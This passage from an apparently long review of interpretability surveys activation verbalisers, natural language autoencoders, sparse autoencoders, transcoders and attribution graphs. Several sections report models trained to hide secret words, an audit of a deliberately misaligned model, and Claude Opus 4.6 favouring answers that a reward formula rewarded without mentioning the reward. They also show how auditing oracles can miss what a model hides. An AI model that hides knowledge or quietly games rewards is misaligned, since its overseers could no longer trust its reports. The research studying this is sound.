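Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They ask the model to repeat or summarise a message, and put the activation where the message should be. They noticed that the model often carries on after it has described the activation. Given an activation for Mount Everest, it may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the reader can't tell whether the tourism was in the activation. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word:

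score = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.6 with the activation and 0.01 without it. Its score is the difference, 0.59, so nearly all of its probability comes from the activation. After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" may have a probability of 0.9 either way, which gives a score of zero. The score is conservative, since a word that is easy to guess from the sentence gets a low score even if the activation contains it.

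In a test on text-based games, SelfIE chose between two possible states of an object, such as open or closed. It was right in 60 to 80% of cases, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, but guessing would be right about half the time.

### Training a verbaliser to answer questions

Language models are not ordinarily trained to read activations in place of words, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one to do so in *LatentQA*. They added an instruction to a prompt, such as to talk like a pirate, and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then ran the target model on the prompt and stored its activations. A copy of the target model received these activations with a question and was fine-tuned to give the right answer. The method, called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), works because the researchers know the right answer from the instruction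 they added.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to make a general-purpose reader. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and any question the user likes, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

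The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at comparable magnitudes. Besides the LatentQA questions, the oracle's training data included seven sets of yes-or-no classification tasks and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about a million examples took only 10 GPU-hours.

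Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, before it was taught to keep secrets. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The margin was smaller on a test with hidden instructions in encoded text, at 59% against 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method without access to internals.

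### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's user must know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. They also note that supervised training only works where researchers already know what an activation contains. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither questions nor known answers. It scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

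Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, whose own weights stay fixed. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

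L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z sampled from AV(h)

AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers rescale all activations to length one, so only their direction matters. If h is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. To put such errors on a common scale, they compare them with the error from always guessing the average activation h_mean:

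variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h_mean‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.4, the NLA explains half of the variance.

Training from plain copies was unstable, because the verbaliser had never received an activation from deep in the network in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages of text at random points, store the activation at the cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be attending to there. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. At this stage the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

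From then on, training uses no reference summaries. Because the verbaliser chooses discrete words, gradients from the reconstruction error cannot pass through the text, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes a group of explanations for each activation, and an explanation receives a higher reward when its reconstruction error is smaller. If four explanations give errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the update makes the last more likely and the first less likely. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step towards the true activations. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its warm-started version, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes.

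The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on more than about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript.

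### Editing a description to change the output

An NLA translates in both directions, which makes an intervention possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

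Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

Then they added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Using the difference helps because errors that the reconstructor makes on both versions cancel out. In one run, the line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the smaller Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

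The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt showed a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token and added the resulting direction. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random direction had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public version.

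These edits show that directions derived from an explanation can influence the output. They test only the words the researchers changed. The rabbit explanation also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reward depends only on how well the reconstruction matches the original activation. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "harbour" for every activation about rabbits. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, so it would learn to turn "harbour" into a rabbit activation, and the pair would receive the full reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective makes the text readable or relates its meaning to the activation. They credit the warm start and the penalty with keeping the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated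 into garbled text even as the variance explained increased. Even with both safeguards, the writing got worse during training.

They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which counts against a code that depends on exact wording. But false claims remain false after these changes, and may be just as useful to the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in an explanation separately, and also scores explanations with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbaliser.

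*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that a wrong description can also pick one out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some evidence from a similar system that Chalnev built independently. The system's explanations retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

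Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLAs confabulate, or state invented details as facts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim about the input text and judge whether the text supported it. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but wrongly claimed that the text mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were at least related to the input text.

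On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Repetition was more useful. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence isn't independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

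The standing advice for reading NLAs is to look for recurring themes and check findings with other methods. This advice is based entirely on claims about the input, which a person can compare with the text. No such comparison is possible for claims about what the model suspects or intends, so their error rate is unknown.

### Privileged information

Even a true description may not reveal anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as what one can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbaliser could recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own general knowledge. Its answer would often be correct, but the user could have got it by giving the text to any similar model.

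Li and colleagues tested this on six of the fact sets used in earlier work. They compared Patchscopes and LIT with a zero-shot baseline, in which the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations. The target and the verbaliser were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy, Llama3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (zero-shot) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
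| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

If the activations had supplied extra information, the verbalisers should have beaten the baseline. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When Llama3 answered from this imperfect reconstruction, its average accuracy was again about 0.64. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the same problem text inversion and identifies it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

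These results show that the benchmarks did not separate reading a model's internal states from reading its input. To test the difference, Li and colleagues gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the names, so that a reader could guess a country from a name, LIT identified the country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

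In the reverse test, a verbaliser trained on the invented facts read activations from a target that had never seen them. A faithful verbaliser should have found no trace of the facts, but LIT's answers matched them in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses, since the verbaliser had learned what kinds of answers were possible.

The attributes may have been hard to extract from the activations by any method. In a related test, with both models trained on the invented facts, a linear probe averaged only about 0.25, much the same as LIT. Li and colleagues also used relatively small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and they do not conclude that verbalisers are useless.

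Some of the evidence for NLAs does not address this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations scored as more informative on five evaluations as training progressed, but they concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five. In their audit of a deliberately misaligned model, they initialised the NLA from the audited model. The verbaliser's weights therefore contained the hidden knowledge from the beginning, and its explanations might have drawn on that knowledge rather than on the activations.

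Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the released NLAs on arithmetic combinations of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations included the expected word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This shows that the verbaliser responds systematically to directions in activation space, but it had already learned how the words were related.

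A better answer comes from their experiments with Taboo models. They took activations from a secret-keeping model and from the original model on the same text, subtracted one from the other, and gave the difference to an NLA trained only on the original model. The NLA recovered the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, when the model had not yet received a request or written any hints. Which word belonged to which model could not be inferred from the text or from the verbaliser's training, so the information must have come from the activations.

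Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo results support the same conclusion for oracles, despite the low success rate. Karvonen and colleagues also report recovering biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a model, the kind of knowledge that LIT failed to read in Li and colleagues' tests. Verbalisers can therefore convey privileged information, but a user can't tell from a sentence alone whether it contains any.

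### Blind spots in activation oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations, an obvious remedy when the oracle struggles with that model, can make the oracle worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, then trained an oracle on each version and compared these oracles with a base oracle trained on the original model.

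For models trained only to give hints without saying the secret word, the base oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Counting close associates of the word as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. The base oracle scored high partly because the test was easy, since some of the activations came from responses in which the model was giving a clue. When the researchers trained models to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

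A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle that failed to output it, and a logit lens showed the oracle suppressing the word before the output. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but didn't help answer the training questions. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could therefore get one that omits exactly what the model is hiding.

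## Reverse-engineering the whole computation

Probes, lenses and verbalisers describe single states of a network. They do not show how the network gets from one state to the next, which is what advocates of "ambitious" interpretability want to know. Chris Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why he and his colleagues at Anthropic had set themselves this goal. Developers would like to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a known range of inputs, but a claim of "never" must hold in the worst case, including on inputs nobody has tried. An account of the mechanism might support such a claim where tests cannot.

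Tests on the four binary inputs can't distinguish the XOR network with two hidden units from a table of four stored answers, but a person can tell them apart by reading the network's formula. When the inputs sum to s ≥ 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, so every pair of inputs that sums to more than 2 gives a negative output. This result covers infinitely many inputs, and a person can prove it without running the network on any of them.

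For a large network, Olah hoped that a complete set of features could play a similar role, because researchers could go through the features one by one, which they could never do with the inputs. He called this idea vague and highly speculative. His more immediate argument was that researchers who look for a concept in a network tend to find it. In an image network, the layer just before a dog-head detector contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, so a linear probe on that layer will find a "dog detector" before the network has built one. Claims about a small circuit are easier to settle because researchers can check them against the weights. Olah wanted such claims to serve as a foundation for larger ones, much as programmers rarely read machine instructions but can fall back on them when in doubt.

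In the personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025) compares the choice to debugging a program. A programmer who inserts print statements learns a little from each run and may form a misleading picture, while a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects this advantage to matter most where competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, so knowing why a safety method works would make it easier to notice when it is about to stop working.

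One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one narrow question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter thought a looser standard of evidence might be attainable but would leave little to separate the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted the research to continue. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method now scores zero on the strictest measures of it. He proposes that researchers work with weaker measures and tighten them over time.

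### From neurons to sparse features

Researchers started with the obvious unit, the single neuron. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus visualised in 2014 what AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had learned to respond to. Early layers detected edges, and deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. Others soon found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

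Olah and others made this work more systematic from 2017 with feature visualisation, which typically starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. By 2020 they were studying how neurons connect and describing an image network as features joined into circuits. Many neurons came in families, such as one detector repeated for different orientations, and the weights between families followed the same pattern. Olah saw this as a reason to think people could understand a network with millions of features, as they can understand a large database if its entries are well organised.

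Language models were much harder to reverse-engineer. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably in part because of superposition, so a label for a neuron describes only some of what it does. Researchers needed a way to separate the features mixed together in these neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by rebuilding each activation h from a large learned dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

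f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first line, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The second line adds up the active entries, each multiplied by its strength, to form the reconstruction ĥ. The columns of W_d are the dictionary directions, and b_e and b_d are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the loss L. The first term of L, the reconstruction error, keeps ĥ close to the original activation. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. In this version, the directions must have length one. Otherwise, training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

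The three features packed into two dimensions show why the penalty is necessary. Their directions, v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and v3 = (−0.5, −0.87), sum to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both v1 alone and 2·v1 + v2 + v3. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If v1 has a true strength of 1 and the SAE outputs f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE outputs 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some later designs use penalties that level off for strong features.

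A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Barez and colleagues date the first SAEs on models with billions of parameters to about mid-2024. A new difficulty with larger dictionaries is that a general feature can split into many narrow ones. A narrow feature can also activate in place of a general one on some inputs, so that a feature for American cities, for example, doesn't activate for New York or Los Angeles.

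### Finding a circuit by activation patching

A dictionary of features describes what a layer contains, but not which parts of the network produced it or use it. Activation patching can help identify those parts, and it works with whole attention heads as well as with features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this example prompt for a task called indirect object identification: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary".

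The researcher first runs the model on this prompt, the clean run, and stores its activations. The counterfactual run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, for example one in which Mary gives John the drink. A convenient measure m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The researcher then repeats the counterfactual run, replaces the output of one attention head with its value from the clean run, and computes

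effect = (m_patched − m_counterfactual) / (m_clean − m_counterfactual)

Suppose m is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the counterfactual run. If patching one head raises m from −3 to 0, the effect is 0.5, meaning that the head's output restores half of the difference. Patching in the opposite direction, by inserting a counterfactual value into the clean run, tests whether the head's original output is necessary. The two tests can give different results when several heads perform the same function.

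Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used causal interventions to find a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. "Name-mover" heads promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the name of the subject, here John. They tested whether the circuit performs like the whole model on its own, leaves out anything important, or includes anything unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps.

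The paper presented this circuit as the largest known end-to-end account of a natural behaviour in a language model, but it covers only one kind of sentence. Gao points out that the circuit is very complex for such a simple behaviour, with 64 channels in each head, and that it doesn't attempt to explain the MLPs. He reports circuits of half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar difficulty, but in models his team trained from scratch to have few connections.

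Patching is also slow, because every replacement needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients:

change in m ≈ (h_new − h_old) · ∂m/∂h

Here h is a part's activation, and ∂m/∂h is the change in m per unit change in each entry of h. One backward pass computes this gradient for every part of the network, so the researcher can rank thousands of parts at once. The estimate is accurate only for small changes in h. Even with an exact ranking, a person would still have to work out what each part means.

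### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined interpretable features with connections between them. SAEs are awkward for this because the effect of a feature before an MLP on a feature after it depends on thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder removes this obstacle by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input through a few active features.

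Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

In these formulas, x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with an SAE, the training loss is a squared error plus a sparsity penalty, but here the error is between the MLP's predicted and real outputs.

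Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, make the circuits shorter. When a model had to name Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. In a similar comparison, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter circuits could be misleading, however, if the original model passed the information along step by step.

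Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token on the research model and 235 on Haiku. They estimate that training a smaller transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 processor.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The replacement agrees with the original too rarely to stand in for it, and its errors grow as they pass from layer to layer.

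Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match comes from the correction, so it does not show that the two models work the same way.

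### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model reaches its output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another.

For these contributions to add up, everything between two features must be linear. The transcoder has already removed the MLPs' nonlinear functions from the path. Two nonlinear steps remain. The attention weights depend on the activations, and normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on its size. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the divisors at the values they had on the prompt. Each head and each normalisation step then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.

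The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

The first factor is the strength of the source, and the second is the total weight of all the linear paths from s to t. Suppose the source has a strength of 2. One path runs along the residual stream and has a weight of 0.4. Another runs through an attention head that gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.5 and multiplies the signal by 0.4, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total path weight is 0.6, so the source contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

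If the target's total input is 1.5 and the source contributes 1.2, the remaining 0.3 comes from other features, the prompt's tokens or error nodes. Removing the source would reduce the input to 0.3, which would switch the target off if its threshold were 0.5. An error node can contribute to other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so most of them have to go. The pruning method first turns each node's inputs into shares that sum to one, ignoring their signs. In the example, if the other contributions are all positive, the source's share is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. If the target in turn supplies half of the output node's input, the source has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the output along this path. With all the shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

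B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

In the last step, researchers label the surviving features by hand and combine those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features for the word "digital" can form one supernode because they matter to an acronym only because the word starts with D. Automatic clustering did not produce all the groupings the researchers needed.

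### A capital, a sum and a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The model was therefore not relying only on a memorised association, though a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin" operated alongside this two-step path.

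The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The J-lens experiments on spiders and ants later used the same kind of swap, with directions from a different method.

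Some of these tests are more informative than others. With attention frozen, suppressing one feature is almost guaranteed to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the prediction and the test use the same fixed weights. The changed answers are better evidence, since they depend on later steps in the original model. Researchers also often had to intervene quite forcefully, pushing features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and they usually chose the layer where the effect was largest.

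The addition study came closest to a complete explanation. Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could record each feature's response to every one. For 36 + 59, Haiku used two main sets of features in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other included a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and determined that the answer ends in 5. Later features combined the two results into 95.

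The intermediate feature is necessary because of how features work. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution p(x) from the first number and a contribution q(y) from the second. Whatever p and q are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, each bracket on the left is above the feature's threshold. At least one bracket on the right must be too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first needs features for particular combinations of digits, which can then activate features for the sum.

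Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last digit would give 92. The two sets of features are therefore largely separate, but this explanation does not correctly predict every digit.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In one list of references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model appears to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A part of the mechanism identified on simple sums thus correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in a very different context, which is the kind of generalisation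 that proponents of the ambitious view expect.

The same case shows how easily labels go wrong. The researchers first labelled the 6-plus-9 feature as "the sum ends in 5", using ordinary text alone. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every sum. A feature about harmful requests can't be tested this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to improvise its rhyme at the end of the line. When they injected a different planned word, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

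Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a set of features in Haiku that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for well-known people and things that suppress this default. When researchers activated the "known answer" features for the invented name Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The model can also make up answers without this intervention when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

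### Where the graphs fail

The published cases are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model did. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

Frozen attention causes many of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Older methods could show this. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B but omits how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

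Unusual inputs cause a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, it refused. The transcoder had been trained on more typical text, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. This result is unwelcome for the ambitious view because the method failed on the kind of input that nobody would have thought to test.

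The graphs also leave out inactive features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the features for declining to answer are off and what turned them off. Researchers can add inactive features by hand if they suspect those features matter, or they can compare the prompt with one about an unknown person.

Finally, a graph covers one prompt. In this respect, Ameisen and colleagues say that their work falls short of the field's goal, which is a set of interpretable parts and connections that are valid on every input. Transcoders do offer a possible way to get there. Part of the connection between two features depends only on the weights:

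V_s→t = (sum of s's output vectors at the layers before t) · (t's input vector)

This number is the same for every prompt. But because millions of features share one stream, many pairs have large values of V by chance, even though the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying V by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together in a large sample of text. The remaining connections are much easier to interpret. For addition, they instead kept the original values of V, but only for features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections between those features were interpretable.

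But relying on joint activity weakens the original argument. It discounts connections that the sampled text doesn't use, even though other inputs might use them. It also misses cases where one feature always suppresses another, since the two are never active together.

### Replications and extensions

Outside researchers can now make attribution graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library and an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, with examples from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, and this training is the most resource-intensive part of the process.

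*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is an informative test because the task already had a partial explanation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which reached 59% token accuracy, and made a graph for this prompt.

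Goodfire found features that were active just before larger numbers in many kinds of text, including prices and a date in Roman numerals, but some of them did not compare the two years as the neurons had. The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14. Many such features acting together could still make the comparison, and Goodfire had selected them using a single prompt. The results support the claim that transcoders find relevant features, but also suggest that a transcoder may divide a computation differently from the network's neurons.

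*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoder circuits to study planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It kept only the 7,500 most influential features, so computing a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the graphs to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It found that influence on the result moves from the part of the network that processes the text prompt to the part that processes the image. Editing features chosen from the graphs overrode a model's usual colours more effectively than editing features chosen because they were active together, but on one of the three models the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

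Attention remains the hardest part to include. The score that decides where a head looks is a product of two activations. If each is a sum of features, the score splits into one contribution for every pair:

score = Σ a_i · a_j · M_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the strengths of features at the two positions, and M_ij depends on the head's weights. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 contributions, and the model computes such a score for every head and every pair of positions. A 2025 follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addresses this problem.

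Software can compute a graph in minutes, so the time people need to read it is now a larger obstacle. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label the features and group them into supernodes, and describes the results as already useful. The evidence comes from one model and 15 reference graphs. The grouping also ignores each feature's layer and position, and how features influence one another, which human readers rely on. In 2023, Olah accepted that interpretability might need such automation to keep up with larger models. He preferred human analysis where possible, because people who use one AI system to check another must first decide whether to trust the checker.

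## Building networks whose steps are readable

Probes, verbalisers and transcoders are extra models that researchers train to describe a network nobody designed to be read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that wherever a bad prediction can seriously harm someone, researchers should instead build models that people can follow.

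### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. She defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. The explanation must misrepresent the black box on some inputs, because a completely faithful one would equal the black box, which could then be discarded. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust either model.

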